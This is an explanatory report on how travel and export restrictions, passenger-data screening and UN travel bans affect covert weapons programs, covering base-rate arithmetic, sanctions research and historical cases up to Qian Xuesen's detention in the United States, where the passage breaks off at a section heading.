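# How well travel and movement restrictions work against covert weapons and technology programs

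## What are movement restrictions, and what would count as success?

A movement restriction is any rule that limits or records the people, equipment or data that cross a border. Governments have such rules for ordinary reasons such as tax, immigration and public health. They also use them against covert programs, meaning weapons or technology projects whose existence, purpose or scale a state hides from other governments. Few such programs can get everything they need at home, so they send students abroad, hire foreign experts and buy machines through trading firms. The students, experts and machines all cross borders, where an official could stop or at least record them.

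The practice dates back at least to the Cold War, when the United States licensed exports to "prevent or delay" military improvements in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*. By the 1990s, American control lists also covered goods useful for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and for missiles. It is hard to say whether these controls work, partly because "work" can mean several things. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, concluded in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) that export controls cannot completely block a weapons program but do raise its cost and difficulty, and so may give other policies time to work. It added that the benefits are hard to measure.

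### The instruments and who can use them

Documentary travel control uses passports, visas, exit permits and lists of banned travellers to control who travels. For example, a consular officer may check a tourist's name against a list before issuing a visa. Carrier information rules require airlines and shippers to send passenger or cargo details to a government before arrival, which is one reason airline websites ask for passport numbers days before a flight. In a bilateral information exchange, two governments share traveller data, watchlists, cargo warnings or intelligence. This allows a border officer who scans a passport to learn that police in the neighbouring country have listed it as stolen.

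Exit control is a state's power to stop its own residents from leaving, or to make them ask permission first. A judge uses a mild form of it when he orders a defendant to hand in his passport before trial.

Export control requires a government licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. A maker of precision machine tools with an overseas order, for example, has to check whether the list covers that model and destination. Many listed goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses, so the licensing officer has to assess the buyer as well as the machine. In the American system that the Office of Technology Assessment described, the lists paired items with target countries, and a catch-all rule covered unlisted goods if the exporter knew that the buyer would use them in a weapons program. The law also covers deemed exports, which are releases of controlled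 technology to foreign nationals inside the country. An engineer may therefore need a licence to explain a controlled design to a foreign colleague in the same office.

How well a restriction works depends heavily on who imposes it. A supplier state can refuse licences only for its own goods and visas only for its own universities. If another country sells the same machine, the refusal may achieve little, which is why the Office of Technology Assessment put cooperation among supplier nations first among the factors that decide whether export controls succeed. A transit state, through whose ports or airports the goods and people pass, can inspect and detain them, but it often has less reason to do so because the trade brings in money and the weapon threatens another country.

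The state running the program has the most power over its scientists, and it will normally use that power to protect the program. An exit ban, for example, keeps experts at work and stops them from taking secrets abroad. The UN Security Council can require all member states to halt a trade or turn back named people, but it has no border officers, so its bans work only as well as the national checks that enforce them.

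### Five outcomes

A restriction may stop a program, either because the state gives up or because it never obtains something essential. It may delay the program's completion. It may make the program require more money or more of its scarce specialists' time. It may displace the activity to another route, place, person or method. It may also expose the program by revealing its existence, purpose or size to an outside government.

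These outcomes can occur together or conflict. A buyer who switches from direct purchases to a chain of middlemen has displaced the trade and probably pays more for the goods. But blocking can conflict with exposure, which depends on activity that a government can observe. Every visa application and licence request leaves a record, and a government that refuses them all may drive the program into channels where nobody keeps records. An intelligence service may therefore prefer to let through a shipment that a licensing office would like to block.

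Counts of refusals are weak evidence about any of the five, because a refused buyer may get the goods elsewhere a month later. Approvals are also a poor guide. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that the dollar values on approved American licences do not show what companies shipped in a given year.

### Measuring what moves elsewhere

Displacement at least allows a simple measure. The displacement share is the rise in flow through other channels divided by the fall in the restricted channel:

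displacement share = rise in other channels ÷ fall in restricted channel

In a hypothetical case, a supplier state bans direct sales of a machine to a country, and direct shipments fall by 100 units a year while re-exports through third countries rise by 70. The displacement share is 70 ÷ 100, or 70%, and the remaining 30% is the net reduction. A share above 100% would mean the country now receives more machines than before the ban. A negative share would mean other channels shrank too, perhaps because the ban scared off middlemen.

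Such a figure is easy to get wrong. If the data record value rather than units, and middlemen add 40% to the price, then 70 million dollars of re-exports are worth only 50 million at the old price, and the true share is 50%. Some of the rise might also have happened without a ban, because trade with the third countries was already growing. The share will be too low if it leaves out smuggling and home production, which don't appear in customs data. The data can also miss diversion, in which legally sold goods are sent on to a buyer or country not licensed to receive them, as has happened in the AI chip trade.

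The net cut can also mislead because it measures a country's total trade, not what reaches its covert program. If the program needs ten machines a year and gets first pick of whatever arrives, a fall in imports from 100 machines to 70 hurts the country's factories, but the program still gets all ten.

### What crime prevention research found

Criminologists have studied displacement for longer and with better data than students of weapons programs have. They ask whether burglars and drug dealers just move nearby when the police close off one opportunity. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of crime prevention projects in 2009, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* reports their results. Displacement appeared in 26% of 572 tests. The opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, appeared in 27%. In those cases, crime also fell in places or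 among targets that the project did not cover.

The 26% figure measures how often displacement occurs, not how much of the crime moves. The evidence on the amount is thinner. In 13 of the studies, the data could be used to compare the crime that moved to nearby areas with the crime that the project prevented. Where crime did move, the amount was on average smaller than the amount prevented. An earlier review by Eck also suggests that displacement is limited, as he found substantial displacement in three of 33 studies.

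Telep and colleagues (2014), in *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, later examined 43 quasi-experimental studies of interventions in wider areas (medium-sized or large) and again found that displacement was not common.

The coding was loose. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each study held evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the percentages are a general guide to how likely each is. The tests also concentrate on what is easiest to measure. Nearly half checked whether crime moved to another place, and 23% of those found that it did. Only 49 of the 572 checked for a change of method, the response one would most expect from a government with engineers and funding.

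The 26% figure is a poor forecast for states, and probably too low. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement is likely when offenders are strongly motivated, know the alternatives, and have other opportunities close at hand. Casual offenders tend to give up, while career criminals are more likely to look for new targets and learn new skills. A government that has decided to build a secret weapon is much more like the career criminal, and it has the money to learn. The Center also warns that some displacement is undetectable because offenders move to jurisdictions that supply no data, and a covert program chooses its routes with that in mind.

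Some of the reasoning applies to covert programs better than the number does. Even highly motivated offenders need time to find new places to operate, so displacing a program may also delay it. Restrictions may well work better on a program's helpers than on the people who run it, because helpers are often less committed. A freight forwarder with a legitimate business, or a professor offered well-paid consulting, may behave like the casual offender and drop out once the risk rises. In a small parallel involving document checks, new identification procedures in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign that the fraudsters had turned to a range of other crimes.

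### Why delay depends on the slowest input

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a program needs trained people, equipment and material, and can pursue all three at the same time. Getting the people takes 5 years, the equipment 7 and the material 6. The program finishes when the last of them is ready, after 7 years.

| Restriction | People | Equipment | Material | Program finishes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
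| None | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 years |
| People delayed by 1 year | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 years |
| People delayed by 3 years | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 years |
| Equipment delayed by 1 year | 5 | 8 | 6 | 8 years |

The program has two years to spare on people, so a one-year delay to them doesn't change the finish date. Planners call this spare time slack. Only the part of a delay that exceeds the slack postpones the finish, so a three-year delay to people postpones it by one year. Equipment has no slack, so a one-year delay there postpones the finish by a full year.

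A government can sometimes delay a project more by targeting something other than its slowest input. In an example from *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009), five tasks form the project's longest chain, and interfering with any one of them delays the project by two weeks. A sixth task, outside that chain, can run two weeks late without affecting the finish date, but interference delays it by six weeks, so the project finishes four weeks late. Brown and colleagues showed the problem to military planners, who typically assumed that the best target had to be on the longest chain.

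Their model also lets the program respond. An outside government chooses which tasks to obstruct, within the limits of its money and diplomatic goodwill. The program sees the choice and replans to finish as early as it can, by spending more to shorten some tasks or by switching to another technical method. In the example above, a program that has lost a year on equipment might pay to win back six months. The restriction has then delayed the program by half a year and raised its costs, so the delay alone understates the effect. Real governments can also watch the response and act again, so Brown and colleagues regard their estimates of achievable delay as conservative.

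This reasoning assumes that somebody knows how long each input takes, but outsiders rarely do. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* (Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2015) treats the durations as random and models a program that tries to minimise its expected completion time. Under this uncertainty, a restriction on people looks more useful than the table suggests, because people may turn out to be the slowest input.

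People also matter because of tacit knowledge, which the table leaves out. This is skill gained by practice that documents do not fully convey. A technician with a full set of drawings may still need years to make a difficult machine run reliably. If staff can gain this skill only by working with the equipment, training can't start until it arrives. If the equipment arrives after 7 years and the crew needs 2 more to master it, the program takes 9 years, and an extra year of learning delays the program by a year. Whether a restriction on people causes any delay therefore depends on whether the program can train its staff while it waits for the equipment, and whether it can hire people who already have the skill.

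### Why the record misleads

Researchers can count successes and failures only among known covert programs, which are not a fair sample. Outsiders learn of a covert program through intelligence or because its owner announces it, as Brown and colleagues point out. Programs that evaded every control and stayed secret are missing from the data, which makes the controls look more effective than they were. The known cases probably also overrepresent programs that bought a great deal abroad, because foreign purchases can reveal a program.

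Deterrence distorts the record in the other direction, because a government that decides not to start a program for fear of penalties leaves no program to count. The states that remain to be punished are those that cared least about the punishment, which is the selection problem. Suppose twenty governments would begin a weapons program if they faced no penalties, the threat of penalties deters twelve of them, and penalties later stop one of the remaining eight. The visible record would show one success in eight, or 12.5%, even though the policy prevented or ended thirteen programs out of twenty, or 65%.

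*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) tested the idea on nuclear weapons, using a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Since the late 1970s, when Congress wrote the penalties into law and the threat became credible, sanctions have generally failed to halt programs already under way but, Miller argues, have deterred states from starting them. States that depended heavily on the United States for trade and security had the most to lose and did not start programs, so the targets of sanctions were mainly isolated regimes. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* counts nearly a dozen states that began nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple that did so afterwards. It names Iran and Iraq, neither of which depended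 much on the United States.

The rule about programs already under way has an exception. Miller (2014) concluded in his doctoral dissertation, based on the cases of Pakistan and Taiwan, that a credible threat of sanctions can halt such a program if the state depends on the United States and underestimated the chance of sanctions when it began. The threat gives that state a reason to reconsider, whereas a state that expected sanctions had already decided to accept them when it went ahead.

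Scholars who reviewed Miller's later book on the subject mostly accepted the case for deterrence. Julia Macdonald, one of the reviewers in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), in *Roundtable XI-9*, raised a difficulty that bears directly on movement restrictions. In the mid-1970s, just as American sanctions policy hardened, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict what aspiring nuclear states could buy. She observed that this makes the effect of American policy hard to separate from the effect of export controls. Some of the decline that Miller credits to the fear of sanctions may be due to these controls, which would have made a program look slower and more expensive before it began. Andrew Coe, another reviewer, complained that the book neglects the Soviet Union, which in his view colluded with the United States to keep the bomb from both countries'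 allies.

Miller measured the effect of threatening to cut off American aid and trade, not the effect of visas, passenger lists or export licences, so his result cannot serve as an estimate for those. It does show how far a low visible success rate can be from the true rate, and it suggests that restrictions should deter best among states that need the supplier for much besides the weapon. Few suppliers have that kind of leverage. Bell et al. (2023) attribute the success of American nonproliferation policy to the country's military, economic and civilian nuclear power, and to a domestic consensus that made its commitments believable.

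Deterrence also requires assuring a state that it can avoid restrictions by forgoing the program. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, Miller argued that the United States had undermined this assurance. Iraq dismantled its weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under crippling sanctions. A government that expects restrictions to remain whatever it does has little reason to forgo the program.

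## Can border checks, passenger data and UN travel bans catch a program's people?

When a covert program's people fly abroad, they leave records with airlines, consulates and border posts, and many governments now collect and search those records. The searches work best on people whose names a government already has. But most of a covert program's staff are unknown to foreign governments, and their own government can give them new names.

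### One traveller, from booking to arrival

Suppose an engineer in a covert missile program wants to visit a maker of precision machine tools in Germany. He books a flight through a travel agency, and the airline's reservation system creates a passenger name record (PNR). According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), this record can hold his dates and route, phone number, travel agent, means of payment, seat and baggage. The airline collects these details to sell him a seat, and nobody verifies them.

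The engineer also needs a visa. A consular officer may have weeks to decide, far longer than anyone who checks him later, and can ask what he does for a living and who invited him. Physics Today's *Sanctions on Iran slow science, slam a scientist* (2010) describes a case in which such questions ended a trip. Akbar Jafari, a physicist at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, had been invited to spend a month in Japan with his former adviser. The adviser asked him to cancel because "government people" wanted an explanation, and Jafari later gathered that they associated his field, superconductivity, with nuclear research. Jafari had no reason to hide his field, but an engineer from a covert program might hide his by applying as the purchasing manager of a pump company.

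The airline sends the passenger name record (PNR) to Germany's passenger information unit between 48 and 24 hours before departure. Each EU country has such a unit to handle this data. The unit's software checks the record against police databases of wanted people and a set of risk indicators. The Commission's examples include a travel agency that traffickers often use, a route longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose, and luggage that does not fit the length of the stay. An official then reviews each hit by hand, partly to remove people who merely share a name with someone on a list.

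At check-in, the airline reads the coded lines in the engineer's passport and sends the authorities his advance passenger information (API), basic identity details such as his name and date of birth. API is better evidence of identity than the PNR because it comes from the passport, but officials have little more than the length of the flight to act on it.

When the engineer lands, a border officer scans his passport. A digital signature on its chip shows that the issuing government made the document and that nobody has altered the data since. ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, runs the directory through which governments share the keys for this check, and 107 states and other issuing bodies have joined it (ICAO, 2026). The officer can admit the engineer, question him further or refuse him entry. If no earlier check has flagged him, the officer sees a genuine passport and a valid visa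 and has little reason to stop him.

### Rules written to catch terrorists

Governments built these systems to counter terrorism and serious crime. The technical duties come from Annex 9 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, in which ICAO sets standards for passenger data. The UN Security Council added legal authority with *Resolution 2396 (2017)*, adopted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind all member states. The resolution responded to the return of foreign fighters from Syria and Iraq. CTED (2020), the Council's counter-terrorism directorate, cites an estimate that more than 40,000 fighters from over 110 countries may have travelled there. It describes collecting, sharing and analysing advance passenger information (API) and passenger name records (PNR) as mandatory for every member state.

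States have been quick to adopt systems for collecting advance passenger information (API) and passenger name records (PNR). About 51 states had an API system in 2014 and about 12 had a PNR system in 2017, according to the United States' *Recognition of the Tenth Anniversary of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2178* (2024). In April 2026, ICAO counted 107 states that require API and 68 that require PNR, using figures from the airlines' trade association. Nearly two-thirds of ICAO's 193 members still don't require PNR.

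A legal requirement also doesn't guarantee a working system. The UN's assistance programme works with 80 states, but only seven use the UN-developed analysis software, according to HSToday's *Mongolia Uses UN Passenger Data System to Identify Smuggling*. Others may use different software, including a system that the United States offers. Mongolia passed its law in January 2023, opened its passenger information unit that December and had the software fully running in January 2025. ICAO has learned that some governments rely on visa and travel authorisation forms instead, which do not meet the standard. Even where the data flow as intended, API alone cannot prevent travel and is only one part of border management, according to a UN report summarised by HSToday.

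The counter-terrorist purpose limits what officials may do with the data. Resolution 2396 asks governments to exchange information on the movements of terrorists and foreign fighters. A weapons engineer on a business trip is neither, and his trip may be legal. Some governments allow wider uses, but EU law confines the use of PNR data to terrorism and a list of serious crimes. The list includes trafficking in weapons and in nuclear materials, as well as industrial espionage, so it may cover a purchasing agent who smuggles parts, but it does not cover an engineer who attends a trade fair and asks questions.

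The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022) narrowed the use of PNR further. It upheld the EU directive on condition that governments interpret it restrictively. Governments may use PNR only against offences that have an objective link, even an indirect one, with air travel. Passenger information units may compare PNR only with databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have under alert. On this reading, a unit could not check every passenger against a foreign missile institute's staff list unless someone had first issued alerts for the people on it.

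Passenger data also has gaps on flights within the EU. A member state may collect PNR only on selected internal routes unless it faces a real terrorist threat, so if an engineer lands in Frankfurt and flies on to Milan, police may have no PNR for the second flight. The Court also barred machine learning systems that change their own risk criteria without human review. This probably hinders the search for program staff very little, because such systems learn from large numbers of past cases and there are few known cases of weapons staff.

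### Why nearly all the flags are wrong

In 2019, automated checks flagged 0.59% of the passengers whose data EU countries had collected. The units reviewed these hits manually, dropped about four in five, and passed the rest, 0.11% of passengers, to the authorities. In 2018, the checks flagged 0.25% and the units passed on 0.04%. At the 2019 rates, the checks would flag 590,000 of every 100 million passengers, and the units would pass on 110,000.

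These small percentages measure only how many people the system selects. The European Commission takes them as a sign that the system is well targeted, but a system could select very few people and still choose the wrong ones. The Court of Justice noted the "fairly substantial number" of false positives in 2018 and 2019, and held that the suitability of the whole system depends on the human review.

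Program staff are much rarer than ordinary criminals. Suppose, hypothetically, that travellers make 100 million trips a year, that a covert program's staff make 1,000 of them, and that the software flags 90% of the staff's trips and wrongly flags 0.1% of all the others. That 0.1% is lower than the share the EU systems flagged in either year.

correct flags = 90% × 1,000 = 900

false flags = 0.1% × 99,999,000 ≈ 100,000

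share of flags that are right = 900 ÷ (900 + 100,000) ≈ 0.9%

An officer who acts on every flag will be wrong more than 99 times in 100 because the base rate, the share of all trips made for the program, is so low. Here it is one in 100,000, so wrongly flagging even one innocent traveller in 1,000 produces about 100 false flags for every program trip. For half the flags to be right, that error rate would have to fall to about one in 111,000.

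Even after human review, most flags would still be wrong. If reviewers discard 81% of the false flags, as the 2019 figures might suggest, and mistakenly discard 5% of the correct ones, 855 correct flags and 19,000 false ones remain. The share of correct flags rises to about 4%. Each of those 19,855 travellers then needs an interview or an investigation, and many will be scientists and buyers on legitimate business.

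Intelligence can improve these odds by narrowing the search. Suppose a tip suggests that the program's buyers are flying from their capital to three cities with specialised suppliers. Travellers make 200,000 trips a year on those routes, and program staff make 500 of them. The same software now produces 450 correct flags and about 200 false ones, so 69% of the flags are right. But the narrower search misses the 500 program trips on other routes, and buyers who notice the scrutiny can switch to those routes.

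| Search | Program trips among those searched | Correct flags | False flags | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 million trips, real names | 1,000 | 900 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| All 100 million trips, mostly false names | 1,000 | 90 | about 100,000 | 0.09% |
| Three routes, real names | 500 | 450 | about 200 | 69% |
| Three routes, mostly false names | 500 | 45 | about 200 | 18% |

### When the state issues the false papers

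In the rows with false names, nine in ten of the program's travellers carry genuine papers in invented names. If the software can match only the remaining tenth, and finds 90% of those, it detects 9% of the program's trips. The number of false flags stays the same because nothing changes for innocent travellers. Roughly one flag in 1,100 is then correct in the search of all trips.

Criminals have to forge or steal passports, and the digital signature on the chip makes forgery harder. But a state with a covert program controls its own passport office, so it can issue a genuine passport in an invented name and sign the chip with its real key. The signature check will confirm that the government issued the passport, but not that the name is true. British police said in 2018 that the two Russians they accused of the nerve agent attack in Salisbury had flown in on genuine Russian passports, probably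 under aliases.

Fingerprints and face images can catch some people who travel under false names. Iranians who applied for American visas in 2010 had to give fingerprints and images of their eyes, according to Physics Today. If an engineer has already applied under his own name, applying again under another can produce a match. But an engineer who has never travelled has no earlier record to match, so the system records his fingerprints and face under the false name. A careful program would therefore choose a person's false identity before his first trip abroad.

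Booking data can also reveal connections between people that their names do not show. In one of the Commission's cases, a suspicious number of convicted sex offenders who needed permission to travel abroad had declared trips to Dubai. Their PNR data showed that they had booked onward flights to places they would not have been allowed to visit, and that the same travel agency employee had made all the bookings. A shared agent, a shared credit card or an odd route could similarly expose program staff who fly through a friendly hub to hide their real destination. But the police base their indicators on the past habits of traffickers and terrorists, and they have far fewer examples of weapons engineers to study.

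False names also have a drawback for the program, because they suit buyers and technicians better than leading experts. A purchasing agent or technician needs only a plausible employer, but a prominent scientist who changes his name loses the publications that get him invited. Some secret projects also use false names at home. A laboratory in Shenzhen reportedly gave a chip engineer an identity card in a false name.

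### UN travel bans

To stop known officials from travelling, the UN Security Council lists them by name and tells every member state to keep them out. These bans are a type of "smart sanction", which Tostensen and Bull (2002), in *Are Smart Sanctions Feasible?*, describe as an attempt to hit the elites responsible for a policy and spare the wider population, after the broad embargoes of the 1990s had disappointed. They doubted that smart sanctions would do much better. They argue that bargaining between Council members who want tough measures and those who want symbolic ones weakens the text, and that neighbouring states hurt by the sanctions let violations through.

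The Security Council's travel restrictions were at first much weaker for Iran than for North Korea. Resolution 1718, adopted in October 2006 after North Korea's first nuclear test, requires all states to prevent the entry or transit of people whom the Council or its sanctions committee has designated as responsible for the country's weapons policies, together with their families. Resolution 1737, adopted that December, only required states to be vigilant about people involved in Iran's sensitive nuclear or missile work and to notify a committee when a listed person entered or passed through. (It also asked them to prevent certain specialised training of Iranians, which is covered in the section on students and researchers.) Kittrie (2007), in *Averting Catastrophe*, ranked the Council's Iran sanctions of December 2006 and March 2007 among the weakest it had ever imposed. Resolution 1803 introduced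 an entry ban for a few Iranians in 2008, and Resolution 1929 extended it in 2010 to those on the earlier lists.

All these bans have exceptions. No state has to refuse entry to its own nationals, so a listed official can always go home. The sanctions committee can also approve a trip for humanitarian need, including religious obligations, or if it thinks the trip would serve the resolution's aims. The last exception is sensible because negotiators sometimes need to meet listed officials.

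UN travel ban lists give consulates and border officers the names of people to look for, which passenger screening cannot do. But the lists are public, so a ministry that finds its chief missile designer on one can send his deputy instead. The bans therefore most restrict people who cannot send a substitute, such as a commander whose personal authority is needed to close a deal.

Qassem Soleimani led the Quds Force, the foreign operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the UN Security Council had put him on its Iran list in 2007. According to news reports in August 2015, he had been in Moscow the month before, at a time when Resolution 1929, which Russia had voted for, obliged Russia to keep him out. If the reports were right, better data would not have helped, because he was one of the most recognisable men in the Middle East and the Russian government was willing to receive him.

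The Iran travel ban lapsed in October 2020 under the timetable of the 2015 nuclear agreement. It returned in September 2025, when Britain, France and Germany used the agreement's "snapback" procedure to restore the earlier UN resolutions. Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, reject the restoration as legally void and so deny that they have any duty to turn listed Iranians away. They are also among the countries where an Iranian weapons official would most want to go. Long before this dispute, Wertz and Vaez (2012), in *Sanctions and Nonproliferation in North Korea and Iran*, called China the "key gatekeeper" to effective sanctions on both programs and thought its policy was unlikely to change much soon.

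#### A disputed name

A list can also contain the wrong person. Resolution 1929 added one individual, the nuclear physicist Javad Rahighi, whom it described as head of a nuclear technology centre in Esfahan. He told Physics Today that he had learned of his listing from television and that the Council had made a mistake. He said he had worked at the centre from 1986 to 1991, spent almost 20 years in other physics departments of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization and then moved to a research institute in Tehran. Reza Mansouri, a former vice minister of science, said that Rahighi had never headed the centre and that "every man in the street in Tehran knows it". A UN spokesperson said only that the listing was based on confidential information.

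The EU sanctioned Rahighi in 2008 and rejected his appeal. Yousuf Makdisi of Brookhaven National Laboratory, who had helped write a letter to the EU supporting him, said Rahighi was on no American list of undesirables, but that nobody could verify that he was uninvolved in weapons work. An atomic energy organisation with hundreds of physicists employs people on civilian and secret work side by side, and a covert program has good reason to blur the difference. Rahighi was also chairing the training committee of SESAME, a research facility in Jordan built to promote cooperation between countries in the region. If he was uninvolved, the ban obstructed open science without hindering weapons work.

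#### What the bans achieve

The most systematic evidence on UN targeted sanctions comes from the Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of scholars and officials who examined the Security Council's cases since the early 1990s. They judged the sanctions effective about a tenth of the time at coercing targets into changing their behaviour. They judged them effective a little over a quarter of the time at constraining targets by making that behaviour harder, and about as often at signalling that targets had broken a norm.

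The Council nearly always combines a travel ban with measures such as arms embargoes and asset freezes, so these rates reflect the combined effect, and the bans' own contribution may well be smaller. Most of the Consortium's cases also concern civil wars and terrorism rather than weapons programs. The Consortium's ranking does fit the two nuclear cases, Iran and North Korea. Wertz and Vaez found in 2012 that sanctions had imposed enormous economic costs on both countries but had not changed either one's nuclear calculations.

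Constraining a weapons program is a more reasonable aim for a travel ban than ending it, since few governments would give up a weapon so that an official can travel abroad. Kittrie also lists deterring other states and preparing the ground for stronger measures among the purposes of sanctions. A ban may partly serve those purposes even if everyone on the list travels freely, although each open violation weakens the signal.

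### Travel records as evidence after the fact

Passenger data may be more useful to investigators than to border officers. A border system has to pick out a few travellers from millions, which creates the base-rate problem. An investigator who already has a name, a company or an address can check where the people linked to it went, who sat next to them and who paid. The Commission says stored PNR data have sometimes been the only means of identifying people involved in a crime. In one of its cases, a passenger information unit noticed suspicious travel by people linked to a company, and the police then uncovered money laundering by individuals they had never heard of. A front company that buys parts for a weapons program could be exposed in much the same way.

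A traveller's records can reveal a great deal once someone examines them. In April 2018, the Netherlands caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in a car beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. They had equipment for breaking into wireless networks and had entered through Amsterdam's airport on diplomatic passports. The Dutch expelled them. The evidence that the Dutch government published that October included two passports with consecutive numbers and a taxi receipt for a ride from a street beside a GRU building to a Moscow airport. The investigative group Bellingcat then searched a leaked Russian vehicle database for the address of one officer's unit and found 305 people with cars registered there.

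The officers were spies on a hacking mission, and border control had let them in. Their exposure still shows the risk a covert program takes when it sends a team abroad. State bureaucracies issue passports in batches, book tickets through a regular office and reimburse taxi fares, so one identified traveller can lead to his colleagues.

In August 2024, an Iranian delegation flew to Moscow. The Financial Times reported a year later that the group, led by the nuclear scientist Ali Kalvand, had presented itself as staff of a consulting firm and visited Russian institutes with dual-use expertise. The newspaper linked members of the group to the Iranian defence research organisation that Western governments associate with nuclear weapons work. It had obtained letters and travel documents, and some of the passports had consecutive numbers and were issued shortly before the trip. No published UN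 or national watchlist had stopped the men, and the UN's own travel ban had lapsed almost four years earlier. The records showed who went and which institutes they visited, but not what the visitors learned.

Evidence of this kind takes time to surface, and privacy law limits how long the police may keep passenger data. The EU directive originally allowed governments to store everyone's PNR data for five years, with names hidden after six months. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that they may keep all passengers' data for six months, and beyond that only if there is objective evidence that a particular passenger poses a risk of terrorism or serious crime. Access to stored data normally requires approval from a court or an independent authority. If an EU police force read about the Iranian delegation in August 2025 and wanted to know whether the same men had toured European suppliers in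 2023, it would probably find no PNR data unless something about the men had raised suspicion at the time.

The Court had strong reasons, since the directive covers everyone who flies into or out of the EU and nearly all of them are innocent. But covert programs run for years, and outsiders often learn who worked on them only near the end, so the most useful records for tracing those people are old ones that seemed unimportant. Airlines, hotels, banks and leaked databases may still hold the same information, which is partly why journalists could reconstruct journeys that border agencies missed.

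### What a second government can add

Each government sees only its own part of a journey. If a program's engineer flies from his capital to Dubai on one passport and from Dubai to Frankfurt on another, the German authorities see an unremarkable businessman arriving from the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates and Germany could connect the two flights by exchanging information. The Emirates would know that the man who arrived on the first passport had the same face as the man who left on the second, and Germany would know whom he planned to visit.

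Partners can also supply names missing from a watchlist. The Dutch operation in The Hague relied partly on British help, and the four officers came under surveillance even though their papers were in order. In the earlier example, such a tip would replace a search through 100 million trips with a search for four people. Resolution 2396 calls for similar cooperation against terrorists. Under it, governments should exchange information on suspects' movements with the countries of origin, transit and destination, and consider lowering the classification of some intelligence so that front-line border screeners can receive it.

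Intelligence services have good reasons to hesitate before sharing names for watchlists. An entry that thousands of border officers can read may reveal that the service has a source inside the program. If the partner's border force is corrupt or has friends in the program, the traveller also learns of the entry and can change his passport or stay at home. Services therefore tend to share their best information with only a few close allies, which often don't include the countries that a program's people travel through.

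Information sharing fails completely when the destination state is a partner in the program. Russia issued no warning about the Iranians its institutes received in 2024, and it had no reason to. Passengers on a direct flight between two cooperating states don't go through a third country's passport control, and both governments can keep the passenger list to themselves. If half of the program's 1,000 annual trips go to such partners, screening everywhere else that detects 90% of program travellers will catch at most 450 of those 1,000 trips, even if all the travellers use their real names. Tighter screening elsewhere also gives the program a reason to move more of its trips to the partner.

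How much a program loses by sending its people to a friendly country instead depends on what that country can offer. An engineer who can no longer visit a German machine maker may find only an inferior machine in the friendly country, and his program will then take longer or accept a worse result. Russia, however, has its own nuclear and missile expertise, so an Iranian weapons scientist who is refused a visa in Europe but welcomed in Moscow may lose very little.

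## Has holding back scientists ever stopped a weapons program?

Border officers can seldom tell which travellers work for a covert program, but a government can sometimes identify and reach a scientist whom another country wants for its missile or nuclear weapons program. This happened in four cases between 1950 and 2002. The United States kept a rocket scientist from going to China for five years. West Germany debated a law against its engineers' work in Egypt while Israeli agents threatened them. Russian police stopped missile designers on their way to North Korea, but nobody stopped a former Soviet explosives expert from working in Iran. Only Egypt's program stopped, and the West German engineers there had jobs waiting at home.

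### Qian Xuesen and China's missiles

Qian Xuesen (spelled Tsien Hsue-shen in older documents) came to the United States as a student in 1935 and became one of its leading rocket scientists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and in 1945 he went to Germany as an Army colonel to question German rocket engineers. In June 1950 the Army withdrew his security clearance because it suspected him of communist sympathies, which nobody ever proved. When he prepared to return to China, officials seized the papers he had packed, which turned out to contain nothing classified. The immigration service held him for two weeks and ordered his deportation, but then forbade him to leave. From April 1951 he needed permission to go outside Los Angeles County. The government hoped his knowledge of rockets would go out of date while he waited.

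Besides Qian, the United States stopped other Chinese nationals with technical training from leaving, starting in late 1950. Foreigners needed no permit to leave, so the government had to issue a restraining order against each person it wanted to keep, as Johnson (1955) explained to his Chinese counterpart in *Despatch 2 from Geneva*. In May 1954 it was still holding 120 of them, according to *Certain Mainland Chinese Prevented from Departing From the United States*, an internal memorandum by Drumright, a senior State Department official. Drumright thought that very few of them, if any, were eminent enough for their work in China to endanger American security. A month later, the State Department (1954) told its delegation in Geneva that the Defense Department had so far found only one person, Qian, who could not be allowed to go.

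Most of the others didn't want to leave. The State Department's list had 124 names, of whom only 57 apparently wished to return to the mainland. The Committee on Educational Interchange Policy later put the total held after 1951 at about 150, of whom only 39 chose to leave once the orders had lapsed.

Restraining so many people also caused diplomatic problems. China was holding Americans in its prisons, and Drumright complained that the restraining orders made China's accusation of hostage-taking look plausible. The orders were first meant to deny China skills, but officials had begun to use them partly to get the American prisoners back. Dulles (1954), the secretary of state, wanted the British diplomat who spoke for the United States in Beijing to make "as much of a bargaining point as possible" of the Chinese detainees' release.

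By late March 1955, the order against Qian was the only one still in force. American and Chinese ambassadors opened talks in Geneva on 1 August, and the United States revoked the order on 3 August, according to Hoover's *Telegram 678 to Geneva* (1955). China had a letter from Qian appealing for help to go home. *Instructions from the PRC Foreign Ministry On the Issue of Chinese Students* (1955) describes how Beijing used the letter to argue that the American restrictions had not really ended. Qian sailed in September, amid rumours that Washington had swapped him for eleven American airmen whom China had just freed.

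#### What the five years cost China

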